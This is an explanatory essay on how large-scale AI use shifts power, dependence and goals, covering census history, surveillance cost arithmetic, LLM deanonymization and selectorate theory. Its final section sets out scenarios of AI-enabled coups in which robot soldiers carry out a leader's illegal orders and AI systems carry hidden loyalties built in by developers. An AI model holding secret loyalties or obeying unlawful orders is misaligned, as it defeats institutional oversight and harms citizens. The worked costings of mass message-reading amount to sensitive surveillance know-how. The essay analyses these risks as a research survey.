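# How AI used at much larger scale could change the power, relationships and goals of its users

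## What it means for an AI system to change its user

People, firms, armies and states use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly for work they already did, such as writing, translating, searching, sorting and planning. Much of the discussion of its effects concerns how well and how cheaply it does that work. Other writing, drawing on political science, sociology, the history of technology and AI safety research, concerns the position of the user. A government that can read every letter has a different relationship with its citizens from one that can read only a few, even if it reads each letter in the same way. In this sense, AI changes its users when it changes their power over other people, whom they need, or what they set out to do. Such changes are older than AI, and a census is an example small enough to examine easily.

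### The punched-card census

*The Machinery of Power* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021) takes an example from the historian Jon Agar. The United States government needed seven years to tabulate its 1880 census. For the more complicated 1890 census it used punched-card machines and, by the paper's account, finished in two. In 1911 Britain used the same kind of machine for a census that asked, for the first time, how many children had been born in each household. Officials tabulated the answers by the father's occupation to inform eugenic policy, at a time when people worried that the working classes were growing faster than the classes above them.

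Before 1890, American census clerks counted people by making tally marks on large sheets and had to start over for every new table, according to Ruggles and Magnuson's *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020*. The 1880 count occupied as many as 1,495 clerks. Herman Hollerith, a former census employee, gave each person a card with holes in set positions for characteristics such as sex and birthplace. When an operator closed a press on the card, pins dropped through the holes into cups of mercury, completing circuits that moved the counters. Clerks could sort the cards by one characteristic and then by another without returning to the forms. The Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* reports that in the trial that won Hollerith the contract, his system prepared the data for tabulation in 5.5 hours, while his two rivals took 44.5 and 55.5 hours.

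The story's figure of seven years for the 1880 census is sound, since the Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing* also gives 1887 as the end of the tabulations. But its figure of two years for the 1890 census can cover only part of the work, because Ruggles and Magnuson date the end of that tabulation to 1894.

The other correction matters more because it concerns cause and effect. Shevlane and Dafoe present the machines as what allowed the British state to ask more in its census. *The Statistical Big Bang of 1911* (Higgs, 1996) reverses the order: eugenicists and public health officials were arguing about why fertility differed between classes, their argument led to the new questions, and the longer census then forced the office to stop counting by hand. The Census Office's *Method of Tabulating Census Results* gave the same reason for the change. Although the office's class scheme responded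 to an agenda the eugenicists had set, institutions like it were increasingly resisting their theories of heredity, according to the Reviews in History review of Simon Szreter's *Fertility, Class, and Gender in Britain 1860–1940*.

So the wish came before the machine, and the machine made it feasible for the office. Clerks punched 6.1 million fertility cards, one for each married couple, and passed each through a sorter about twenty times on average. At the sorters' top speed of 15,000 cards an hour, that would take more than 8,000 machine hours.

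The effects here are hard to separate. An office could produce more tables, in more detail, from more people, but the relation between the state and the population also changed. Szreter (2010) notes in *The fertility census of 1911 and the professional model of social classes* that every head of household in the country now had a statutory duty to answer questions about fertility, which no earlier census had imposed. Such a relation can change again after the count is over. Ruggles and Magnuson write that American census officials helped to plan the internment of Japanese Americans in the 1940s.

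The remaining effect is on the user's aims. With machines, the London office could compare family size by class across the whole country. Higgs records that it then used its new processing power to assign deaths in institutions back to the place where the person had lived, and to adopt an international list of causes of death. An American census engineer, Anthony Berlinsky, complained in 1950 that when he had built a machine for forty columns of facts, "those guys upstairs had to go think of 20 more questions". The London office had adopted machines to answer questions it already had, while Berlinsky's machine prompted people to add new ones. Similarly, users can adopt AI to pursue aims they already have, and can form new aims because of what it makes possible.

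### Power, dependence, goals, scale and scope

Power here means power over people. The definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they do anyway, has no power over them. A policeman who turns traffic that would have gone straight on does. Dahl also proposed a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A intervenes, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not. Then the amount of A's power is

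M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl imagined a student with a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. Now suppose call centre staff follow the company's script in 60 per cent of calls when nobody checks. Their manager has an AI system score every call and ties bonuses to the scores, and the figure rises to 90 per cent. The manager has gained power of 0.3 over this one small part of the staff's conduct.

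Dahl doubted that anyone could add amounts of power into a total. He could get ten students to take an examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say who had more power, because the number of people, the kind of behaviour and the change in probability have no common scale. Shevlane and Dafoe name the same three directions in which automation can extend power, which are over more people, with a higher rate of success, or over more of what each person does. Anyone who claims that AI has made a government more powerful should therefore say in which direction. The general ability to get things done is better called "capacity", since a hospital can increase it by reading X-rays faster without gaining power over anyone.

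Dependence is how much one party needs what another supplies and cannot get it elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, made it the basis of power. In his account, B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about something that A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it from someone else, allowing for the cost of switching. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

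P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson treated power as a potential that exists even when A asks for nothing, whereas Dahl's measure compares what happens with and without an attempt by A. This makes dependence the more useful idea for changes in which nobody gives a new order. For example, a shop that sells abroad might rely on one freelance translator. If an AI system translates well enough, the shop depends on her less, and she has less power to set a price or a deadline, even though nobody has done anything to her. The shop also begins to depend on whoever supplies the AI, a little if there are several suppliers and a good deal if there is only one.

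The American census office made this exchange with Hollerith. It expected his machines to save $580,000 in wages on the 1890 count, and in return it came to rely on a single supplier, whose rents a later director thought exorbitant. Ruggles and Magnuson report that the office then obtained $40,000 from Congress, recruited four of Hollerith's engineers and opened its own machine shop in 1907. In Emerson's theory, finding another source, such as this shop, is one of four ways an unequal relation can move back towards balance.

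A goal is an outcome that an actor works towards, not just one it would welcome. An amateur historian may always have liked the idea of tracing every family in her village. If an AI system can transcribe thousands of pages of old handwriting for her, the idea becomes a goal, and she sets a budget and a deadline for it.

Two further terms describe the AI system's work. Scale is how many cases, people or copies the system handles while doing the same kind of task. A bank increases scale when it goes from checking a sample of payments for fraud to checking all of them. Scope is how many kinds of task the system has and how much authority it has in them. An AI office assistant that only drafts replies has narrow scope. It has wide scope if its owner also lets it send the replies, book travel and pay invoices. Dahl used "scope" differently, to mean the range of B's behaviour that A can affect.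 The machines of 1911 had enormous scale but almost no scope, because they made no decisions.

### A test for a change in kind

More scale or scope may leave a user doing more of the same. Three questions help to tell when it has done something else:

- Has a limit that others relied on gone?
- Has the change altered who needs whom?
- Can the user now pursue an aim that was out of reach before?

A yes to any of them marks a change in kind. Three noes mean a change of degree, however much money it saves.

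Using AI only to answer email faster may be very valuable to a firm, but it doesn't change the firm's power, relationships or goals. Customers might wait ten minutes for a reply instead of a day, but none of them relied on the delay. The firm still needs its customers, who can still take their business to a competitor, and its staff, who check the drafts and handle the hard cases. Its goal is still to keep its customers, as it was last year.

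The same firm could also use the same software to send planning offices a separate, well-argued objection to every building application a rival makes anywhere in the country. There may be no rule against this. Planning offices had relied on a practical limit, meaning an expense or difficulty that restrains conduct without a law, because a good letter took somebody an afternoon to write. The software would remove that limit without being any cleverer than in the earlier case. The firm would also have a new aim, to hold up a rival everywhere at once, which no sensible manager would have considered when a person had to write each letter.

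A difference of degree can also become a difference of kind when it crosses a threshold. William Rush Merriam, who directed the American census after 1890, remarked that under the old methods clerks would eventually be unable to finish tabulating one census before the next began. Faster counting saves wages until that point, after which the country cannot have a complete census without it.

The village historian passes this test although her project threatens nobody, so passing it does not show that a change is important. To identify changes that matter to a whole society, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) suggests asking whether a change is practically irreversible, how many areas of life it affects, and how large it is. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources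 to try. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed war irreversibly but left much of daily life unchanged, whereas electricity changed nearly everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also thought that wider use of existing AI surveillance could irreversibly change the powers of states without any technical advance, in which case scale alone would produce a change in kind.

### When the AI does exactly what its user asks

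Much research on catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems with aims of their own. A system may learn a somewhat different objective from the one its developer intended and, if it is capable enough, may seek resources or resist correction to achieve that objective. An AI that faithfully serves its user removes that worry, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. They count the permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future as one of three extreme outcomes, alongside extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and note that this loss could happen gradually, while people remain alive and even prosperous.

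The three questions show how faithful service could contribute to such an outcome even if no AI system malfunctions. Suppose a government orders an AI system to find everyone who is organising a strike, and the system does so quickly and accurately. The labour that such a search once required had helped protect organisers. If other systems do the strikers' jobs, the government and the employers no longer need to bargain with them. A ruler may then come to see ending all organised opposition as a practical plan. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the philosopher Toby Ord's fear of an "unrecoverable, enforced dystopia", in which a very stable totalitarian regime uses such technology to control the world. They also cite Nick Bostrom's argument that humanity might need more surveillance to survive certain other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

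Developers can look for signs that an AI has aims of its own by testing whether the system does what they meant. Such tests will not find any danger from an AI that faithfully serves its user, because that danger lies in the user's purpose or in the weakness of everyone else's position. Better obedience may even increase this danger, because a ruler can entrust more to a system that never refuses. A system that refuses some orders protects against a bad user, but only if its refusals do not come from aims of its own. One decision can carry both risks. For example, a general who replaces soldiers with machines no longer needs the soldiers' consent, but depends entirely on the machines' reliability.

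None of this makes the outcome likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from a harmful use to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. Handing work to AI is not a loss of control as long as people keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise thought that whether surveillance permanently weakens dissent depends more on politics than on technology.

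### AI use in late 2026 and four views of where it leads

In 2021 Shevlane and Dafoe could cite systems that classified posts, recognised faces and wrote convincing news articles. They treated systems that choose their own means towards a goal as a future development. By December 2026 these systems, called agents, are ordinary products. They plan, use other software and often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A user can also run many copies side by side, so both the scale and the scope of use have grown. It is easier to establish what agents can do than how much authority organisations have given them, or what has changed around those organisations as a result.

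There are four competing views of what further growth in AI use would do. The first is that AI makes it easier to watch, judge, instruct and persuade people, and so strengthens the states, employers and platforms that already have power over others. The second is that AI frees rulers and owners from needing soldiers, officials and workers. This could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over economies, states and culture without any AI seizing power. A more sceptical view is that organisations adopt technology slowly, and that laws, professions and markets will limit the change. The most hopeful view is that widely available AI gives weaker parties skills that only the strong could once afford.

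They disagree on four questions. Do large-scale monitoring and persuasion change how states treat their citizens, or only make old methods cheaper? Will armies, firms and governments need fewer people, and if so, whom will they need instead? Do new capabilities change what actors want, or only what they can get? And do these changes happen faster than institutions and rivals can respond?

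## The view that cheap information work strengthens those who already govern others

Getting people to do what they would not otherwise do takes work. A tax office may have the legal right to fine a shopkeeper who hides her takings, but it affects her conduct only if somebody checks her accounts and sends her the fine. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the task-based view of power. Machines that do some of the work can extend the office's power even if its laws and budget stay the same. One of their examples is a rubber stamp. In 1942 the physicist C. P. Baker marked every page of a long report "SECRET" by hand, then used the last page to plead for a stamp.

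This view holds that if AI makes information work very cheap, most of the benefit will go to those who already enforce laws, pay wages or have records to search.

### The work that power takes

Shevlane and Dafoe divide the work into collecting data about a person, processing the data to decide on a response, and carrying out the response. A speed camera system automates all three steps. The camera bounces radio waves off a passing car, works out its speed and compares it with the limit. If the car is too fast, the camera takes a photograph, software reads the number plate, a central computer looks up the driver, and a fine goes out by post. Deciding whether to respond only requires comparing two numbers, so machines could punish speeding long before they could punish something like rudeness to customers.

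The response can take four forms. A restriction makes an action impossible or very difficult. Gatekeepers in medieval cities asked arriving travellers a standard list of questions and kept some of them out, and in 2016 the automatic brakes of a hijacked lorry cut short an attack on a Berlin Christmas market. An incentive rewards or punishes, as when Uber automatically suspends drivers who accept too few trips. An instruction tells someone likely to obey what to do next. Uber's app instructs a driver whenever it sends them to a fare, and the telegraph allowed governments to send far more instructions to distant diplomats. Persuasion works through a message. In March 2020 the health service in England was sending daily texts to more than a million people it had identified as extremely vulnerable to COVID-19 and wanted to stay at home.

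All four need somebody, or something, to make sense of the data. Shevlane and Dafoe name four capabilities with which AI can take over that part:

- It handles varied data, including images, speech and ordinary prose, and converts one into another, so that a phone call in one language becomes searchable text in a second.
- It identifies people by face, voice, walk or style of writing.
- It evaluates behaviour, by sorting or scoring what people do against a concept such as politeness.
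- It predicts how a person will respond, so that the sender can choose the version of a tax reminder most likely to get this particular person to pay.

Identification gets the most public attention, and Shevlane and Dafoe think it gets too much. Evaluation is the larger break with older computing. Employers could always have a computer count hours or average customer ratings, so they managed by what they could count. A system that can judge whether a clerk was polite, or whether a man in the street is part of a riot or on his way to the shops, can be used to enforce standards that previously needed a human observer. In 2021 it still took many labelled examples to teach a machine a new concept of this kind, but that obstacle was already shrinking. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recounts that researchers showed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could sort texts accurately enough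 for many practical purposes after seeing only a few examples, and that others pointed out one such purpose was "identifying political dissent".

The account covers only power that someone deliberately exercises over particular people. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that it leaves out ideology and the advantages people have simply from their position in society. It describes how an inspector, a manager or a censor gets results, but does little to explain why people accept their authority.

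### Why spreading AI need not spread power

Millions of people can rent the same AI models that governments use, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this will even out power, because doing the tasks well is rarely enough. Suppose a tenants' association and a city's housing department both use a model to check every rental advertisement in the city for illegal terms. Both find the same landlords, but the department can fine them, while the association can only write to them or to a newspaper. The department's advantage comes from what Shevlane and Dafoe call background power resources, such as legal authority, reputation and money. States and large firms have an outsized share of these and are also best placed to collect data on individuals. Spreading AI therefore "will not necessarily diffuse power", and in many areas will multiply the force of existing authority. *From Democracies to Autocracies*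 (2026) takes a similar view of repression, arguing that AI systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices and cut the labour they need, but do not originate them.

Data is the weakest part of this argument because the word covers both the training data that teaches a model its skills and the personal records the trained model then works on, such as a customer's payments or a driver's journeys. Owning a large private collection of training data used to be a serious advantage, but Shevlane and Dafoe themselves note that large general models need less data to learn a new setting, which could let many more actors compete. Access to personal records has not widened in the same way. A bank's critics cannot see its customers' payments, however good their software is. So the argument is strongest where power depends on private records or legal force. It is weaker for persuasion, since anyone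 can write to a stranger after reading her public posts.

Shevlane and Dafoe also make this argument briefly, in the conclusion of a paper that they say only scratches the surface of who gains most. They give reasons for expecting concentration but do not compare cases in which AI spread.

However, a state that once employed its own clerks may now rent AI to do their work, and the company supplying it can refuse. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense came into dispute over how far the department could use the models for surveillance and for compiling information about people in the United States. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, reports that the dispute cost Anthropic its government contract and set off a legal battle over the government's designation of the company as a national security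 threat. Anthropic could withhold its models, but the department could withhold money and attach a damaging legal label, the resources that Shevlane and Dafoe have in mind. A supplier's refusal also matters less when the customer can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Practical limits that protect people as a law would

The task-based account explains how a ruler gains power when information becomes easier to process. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden had already described the same change from the side of the people who lose protection. He starts with court files, which are open to the public and often contain social security numbers and bank details. For most of the twentieth century that did little harm, because a snoop had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for box after box and search thousands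 of pages by eye. No law banned searching the files for strangers' finances, because the effort involved was protection enough. That protection disappeared once courts put searchable documents online.

Surden calls such an obstacle a latent structural constraint when nobody created it to keep people out. The labour of searching paper files was one example, whereas a fence is an explicit constraint because it was built for that purpose. He argues that a latent constraint can be treated as something like a right, drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom a person has a right against interference when others have a duty to refrain from it. If difficulty makes others refrain just as reliably, the person has much the same protection.

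In one respect the protection is better than a law. A law lets the offender act and threatens him with an expected cost, which is roughly

expected cost = probability of detection and conviction × penalty

and he may decide that the offence is worth it. A practical limit stops him beforehand and needs no police. But it lasts only as long as the expense does. When a new technology removes the expense, people lose the protection as surely as if a legislature had repealed a statute, except that no legislature debated it. Surden calls this a rights-shift. He thinks the comparison should affect the politics too, since a law passed afterwards would continue an old protection and not create a new one.

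Surden also cautions, as writers on surveillance often do not, that practical limits block useful conduct along with harmful conduct. The labour of searching court files kept snoops away, but it would also have kept away a tenant who wanted to know how often her landlord had been sued. Losing a practical limit is therefore not a harm in itself, and he recommends that lawmakers forbid the conduct they object to and leave the rest free.

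*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one such limit has weakened. People who post under a pseudonym have relied for protection on the hours an investigator would need to identify them. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, had a language model summarise their posts and remove names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. The rate would probably be lower among users who try harder to hide, since these 338 had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The agent relied on clues a skilled investigator would also have spotted, and Lermen and colleagues argue that the lower cost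 is what is new.

### The price of following a car for 28 days

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, treated cost as a practical limit on surveillance. Prompted by the US Supreme Court's Jones ruling on GPS tracking, they estimated what federal agents would spend to follow one car secretly for 28 days. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour with benefits. Covert pursuit takes five cars with an agent in each, so that one can follow whichever way the target turns, and each car costs about $5 an hour to run. The total is $275 an hour, or $184,800 for 28 days. Using a GPS device instead costs $240, which covers two agents for an hour to attach it, two for an hour to remove it, and a $40 monthly fee.

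| Method of tracking one target | 1 day | 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $240 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $100 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $125 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $30 |

The phone companies' charges date from 2009, and all the figures leave out the cost of buying equipment, but the pattern is clear enough without exact numbers. A beeper saves less than two thirds of the cost of five-car pursuit, because two agents must still stay within a few miles of the target at all times. A GPS device needs no agents between attaching it and removing it, and five-car pursuit costs 770 times as much.

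At the time of the ruling, the FBI had 3,000 GPS devices in place. Bankston and Soltani calculated that following 3,000 targets by car would take 15,000 agents on duty at every hour of the day, when the bureau had 13,785 agents. The actual shortfall would be larger, because agents work in shifts. At the fifty-hour week Bankston and Soltani used to derive agents' hourly cost, keeping 15,000 on duty around the clock would take about 50,000 agents.

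From these figures, Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule for American courts. Under this rule, a new technique that cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, so the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches should apply. GPS tracking meets the test when compared with a beeper, but a beeper does not when compared with a five-car pursuit. These results match how the Supreme Court had treated the two devices on public roads. Bankston and Soltani call the factor of ten "admittedly somewhat arbitrary", but defend it as something a court can check, unlike a judge's guess about what the public expects.

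Choosing what to compare is a bigger problem for the rule than its tenfold threshold. Soltani's *The Cost of Surveillance* describes GPS tracking as 28 times cheaper than following a suspect, which is right for one day of tracking but far too low for 28 days. The rule also compares each new technique with the one before it, so three in a row, each at a fifth of the previous cost, would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without ever reaching the threshold.

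Bankston and Soltani say that their 2014 table counts only the cost of acquiring location data, not the cost of reviewing it or using it in an investigation. The omission hardly matters for one car, since an agent can look over a month of journeys on a map fairly quickly. But reviewing letters, calls and messages can easily cost more than acquiring them, because somebody has to understand them. AI cuts this review cost. An essay in The Argument distinguishes surveillance by language models from earlier kinds on the grounds that the models interpret information as well as capture it.

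### The price of reading a million people's messages

An example with invented round numbers shows roughly how much AI cuts the cost of reading people's messages and posts. Suppose a million people each write 1,000 words a day, and a government wants all billion words read. At 250 words a minute, that takes 4 million minutes, or about 66,700 hours, so the government needs about 8,300 people reading eight hours a day. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, these readers would cost $3.3 million a day. At a fifth of that wage, they would still cost about $670,000 a day.

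Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a billion words is about 1.33 billion tokens. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, listed its cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens of input, which puts the day's reading at $133. Output costs $0.50 per million tokens, so having the model write 500 tokens of reasoning about each person before it gives a verdict adds $250. With GPT-6 Astra, the most capable general model on the list, the day's input would cost about $13,300, still a small fraction of the human wage bill. With Luna, a year's input costs about $49,000, less than half of what Bankston and Soltani counted for one FBI agent.

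The price is also falling quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor in July by roughly 80 per cent, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Before that cut, the day's reading would have cost well over $1,000. Between early July and the autumn the price fell about tenfold, first by a factor of five and then by a factor of two. A court that applied the tenfold rule to each step separately would have missed the overall fall.

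This sum includes the cost of reviewing messages, which Bankston and Soltani left out, but omits the cost of collecting them, which they counted. The government must still get hold of the messages, which may mean ordering companies to hand them over. Encryption, which Surden classes as an explicit structural constraint, can still prevent the government from reading them. The sum also assumes that a cheap model reads well enough for the purpose.

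### When false alarms outnumber the targets

That assumption is open to a serious objection. Suppose that 100 of the million people are planning what the government fears. The system detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everybody else, which would be very good for a judgement about intentions. It finds 99 of the 100, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are planning what the government fears.

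Rarity produces this result, whoever does the reading. If π is the share of real targets in the population, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, then the share of flagged people who are real targets, which statisticians call precision, is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With π at one in 10,000, d at 0.99 and f at 0.01, precision is 0.0098, so only about 1 per cent of the people flagged are correctly flagged. Eight thousand human readers with the same error rates would have produced an equally inaccurate list. If the system makes new mistakes every day, after 100 days it will have flagged about 63 per cent of innocent people at least once. If it wrongly flags the same people each time, for example because they are often sarcastic, the list stays near 10,000.

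Working through the first day's list of 10,098 names at four hours a person would then take about 5,000 working days and, at $50 an hour, cost about $2 million. Following each person with five cars for 28 days would cost nearly $1.9 billion. Reading is now almost free, and the scarce resource is follow-up, which for a suspected crime usually means detectives, lawyers and courts.

Part of the follow-up is also information work, which AI can make cheaper. GPS devices for everyone on the list would cost $2.4 million, and location data at Sprint's old rate would cost about $300,000. An agent like the one that Lermen and colleagues built, at $1 to $4 a person, could look into all of them for $10,000 to $40,000. If this second check recognised 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the innocent, the list would shrink to about 89 real targets and 100 innocent people,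 few enough for a modest police unit. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both take the same joke seriously, the second will confirm the first's error.

The government could also act only when the system is very confident, and accept that it will miss most of its targets. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match to find, their method could still identify 9 per cent of those who do, with nine in ten of its answers correct. This estimate is less certain than it looks, because they tested only 5,000 people without a match. By their formula, such precision allows about one false match per million such people, so the system must have made none in the test at that setting. A single false match would have reduced the precision to about 4 per cent.

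### Whether crude tools are enough to intimidate

Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated the complaint that AI judgements are often inaccurate or biased, and replied that the judgements will often be "sufficiently functional" for those who use them. They do not say which uses tolerate the most error, but intimidation is an obvious candidate, since a ruler who wants people to be afraid may not mind frightening some people the AI has misjudged.

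The same numbers partly support this reply. With precision under 1 per cent, a flag is useless to a detective as evidence, but the threat of being flagged can still deter people from protesting. A person deciding whether to join a protest cares how much joining would raise her own risk. If the government penalises everyone the system flags, she faces a 99 per cent chance of a penalty if she joins and a 1 per cent chance if she stays at home. That gives her a strong reason to stay at home, even though nearly everyone penalised is innocent.

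There is a limit to how crude the system can be, though. Suppose it flags 60 per cent of protesters and 40 per cent of everybody else. It then puts 400,000 people on the list, and she still has a 40 per cent chance of a penalty if she stays at home, so she gains much less by obeying. The threat also weakens if the police cannot punish everyone on the list. Suppose they can arrest only 1,000 people, chosen from it at random. With an accurate system, joining the protest raises her risk of arrest from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent, which may well deter her. With the crude system, joining raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent.

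How much errors hinder the government therefore depends largely on the kind of penalty. Arrests and trials need staff, whom 10,000 false alarms would overwhelm. Restrictions may need almost no staff, because software that can already block a forbidden link in a private message could also close an account or refuse a train ticket. The government could restrict everyone on the list so cheaply that it would not need to check the list at all. The reply to the objection from errors is strongest here, since the mistakes would do considerable harm to innocent people and very little to the government.

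Fear also depends on what people believe, so a government might frighten people by bluffing about a system it doesn't have. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites a warning that cheap classification of dissent could lead people to censor themselves because they think somebody is watching. That is a forecast, and error rates can't be used to estimate how many people would fall silent. But the lower cost does make the threat more believable. A government that claimed to read everything used to need thousands of readers, and people could reasonably doubt that it had them. They have less reason to doubt the claim when the reading can be done for $133 a day. However, people who believe it will also write less freely, so a system that was 99 per cent accurate on candid messages will have to identify its targets from messages written to sound harmless.

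## The view that AI lets rulers and owners do without other people's cooperation

This view holds that rulers and owners treat people tolerably partly because they need them as soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and that AI could end the power this need gives people. Even a government that can read every message needs police officers to make arrests, soldiers to guard ministries and workers to earn the incomes it taxes. On Emerson's account of power, these people have some power over the government because it needs them, even if none of them ever threatens to stop work.

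*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the premise in its most general form. People keep economies and states serving human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting, and partly by being necessary. States that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and states that needed motivated soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Tax collection also depends mostly on people who pay willingly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being necessary has protected people more than voting has, and that this is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need its people.

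This view leads to two predictions. One is that somebody will deliberately use AI to seize or keep power. The other is that people will lose influence without anyone intending it, because firms, officials and consumers each make sensible choices about using AI.

### How many supporters a leader must keep

Political scientists had a theory of what leaders do when they need fewer people's support long before anyone applied it to AI. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every country by two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine W. In an autocracy,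 the selectorate may be the members of the ruling party or the senior military officers, and the winning coalition a small group of them.

A leader can reward her coalition with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and well-paid posts, which go only to the people she chooses. She can also provide public goods, such as reliable courts and national defence, which benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each, which they will prefer to the public good. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good.

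A simplified linear version shows where the switch comes. Suppose that one unit of money spent privately gives each supporter 1/W, and that one unit spent publicly gives everybody a benefit worth a. Public spending then pleases the coalition more only if

W > 1/a

In the $1,000 example a is 0.02, so the leader switches to public spending when she needs more than 50 supporters. In a country where a is 0.001, the threshold is 1,000. Suppose the ruler needs 50,000 soldiers to hold that country. A unit divided among them gives each soldier 0.00002, while a unit spent on courts or roads is worth 0.001 to each, fifty times as much. If machines replace the soldiers and she needs only 200 technicians, a unit divided among the technicians gives each of them 0.005, five times what they would get from public spending. She now does best to pay the technicians and neglect the courts, even though the courts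 are worth as much to everyone as before.

In the linear version, the change is all or nothing. In the full model, each extra unit of either kind of good adds less than the one before, so leaders provide a mixture that shifts towards private goods as W falls.

What the technicians can demand depends on how easily she could replace them. In the theory, a supporter who helps a challenger into office has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, so a large pool of possible replacements keeps supporters loyal and cheap. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give a version of the model from which the price follows. If the leader provides only private goods, supporters value them in proportion to their amount, and next year's income counts for δ times this year's, she must pay her coalition this share of her revenue:

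share = (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

If δ is 0.9 and a million people could do the technicians' work, the 200 technicians share about 10 per cent of the revenue. If only 250 people in the country could do it, they share 36 per cent. AI that only a few specialists can run would therefore give them strong bargaining power, while a ruler whose AI almost anyone could supervise would keep about nine tenths of the revenue to spend as she liked.

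The theory also covers where the revenue comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write a government's income as

R + N × r × f(g)

where N is the number of taxpayers, r the tax rate and f(g) what each of them produces, which rises with the public goods g. R is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. A ruler who lives on taxes has a reason to keep people healthy, informed and free to move about, although people who can speak and assemble freely can also organise a revolt. A ruler who lives on R can take those freedoms away at little cost. Income from AI would belong in R if the AI did most of the work.

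Researchers dispute how well the theory fits real countries. Its best-known claim is that most of the good effects of democracy come from the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the statistical method behind this claim suffered from omitted variable bias, so the effects of something left out of the analysis could be mistaken for effects of coalition size. Their criticism doesn't affect the theory's arithmetic, but that arithmetic describes only a leader whose first aim is to stay in office.

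### Coups without soldiers who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) is about people who might reduce W on purpose. The people most likely to do so are heads of state, military leaders and the heads of leading AI companies.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but plotters need those soldiers to obey and the rest of the army not to intervene. Both are hard to arrange in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who expects a coup to fail has a strong reason to refuse to join it, so plotters try to make success look inevitable. Even after they take the capital, they need the cooperation of civil servants and workers, who can strike.

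Forethought asks what would happen if AI could replace all these people. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design, hacking and persuasion, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. In April 2025 it said that such systems were far beyond anything then available, but that many researchers and company leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It names three risk factors.

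AI staff might be loyal to a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that fears war hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The head of state argues that they should obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of them carry it out. In another scenario, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that make only minimal checks on whether his instructions are legal. Leaders also want obedient staff for ordinary reasons, so either arrangement could arise even if nobody was planning a coup when the machines were bought.

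AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the executives of a leading AI developer would be best placed to build in such loyalties. In 2025 it judged that doing this to a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, but expected it to become easier once AI does most of the work of building AI and few people review the results.

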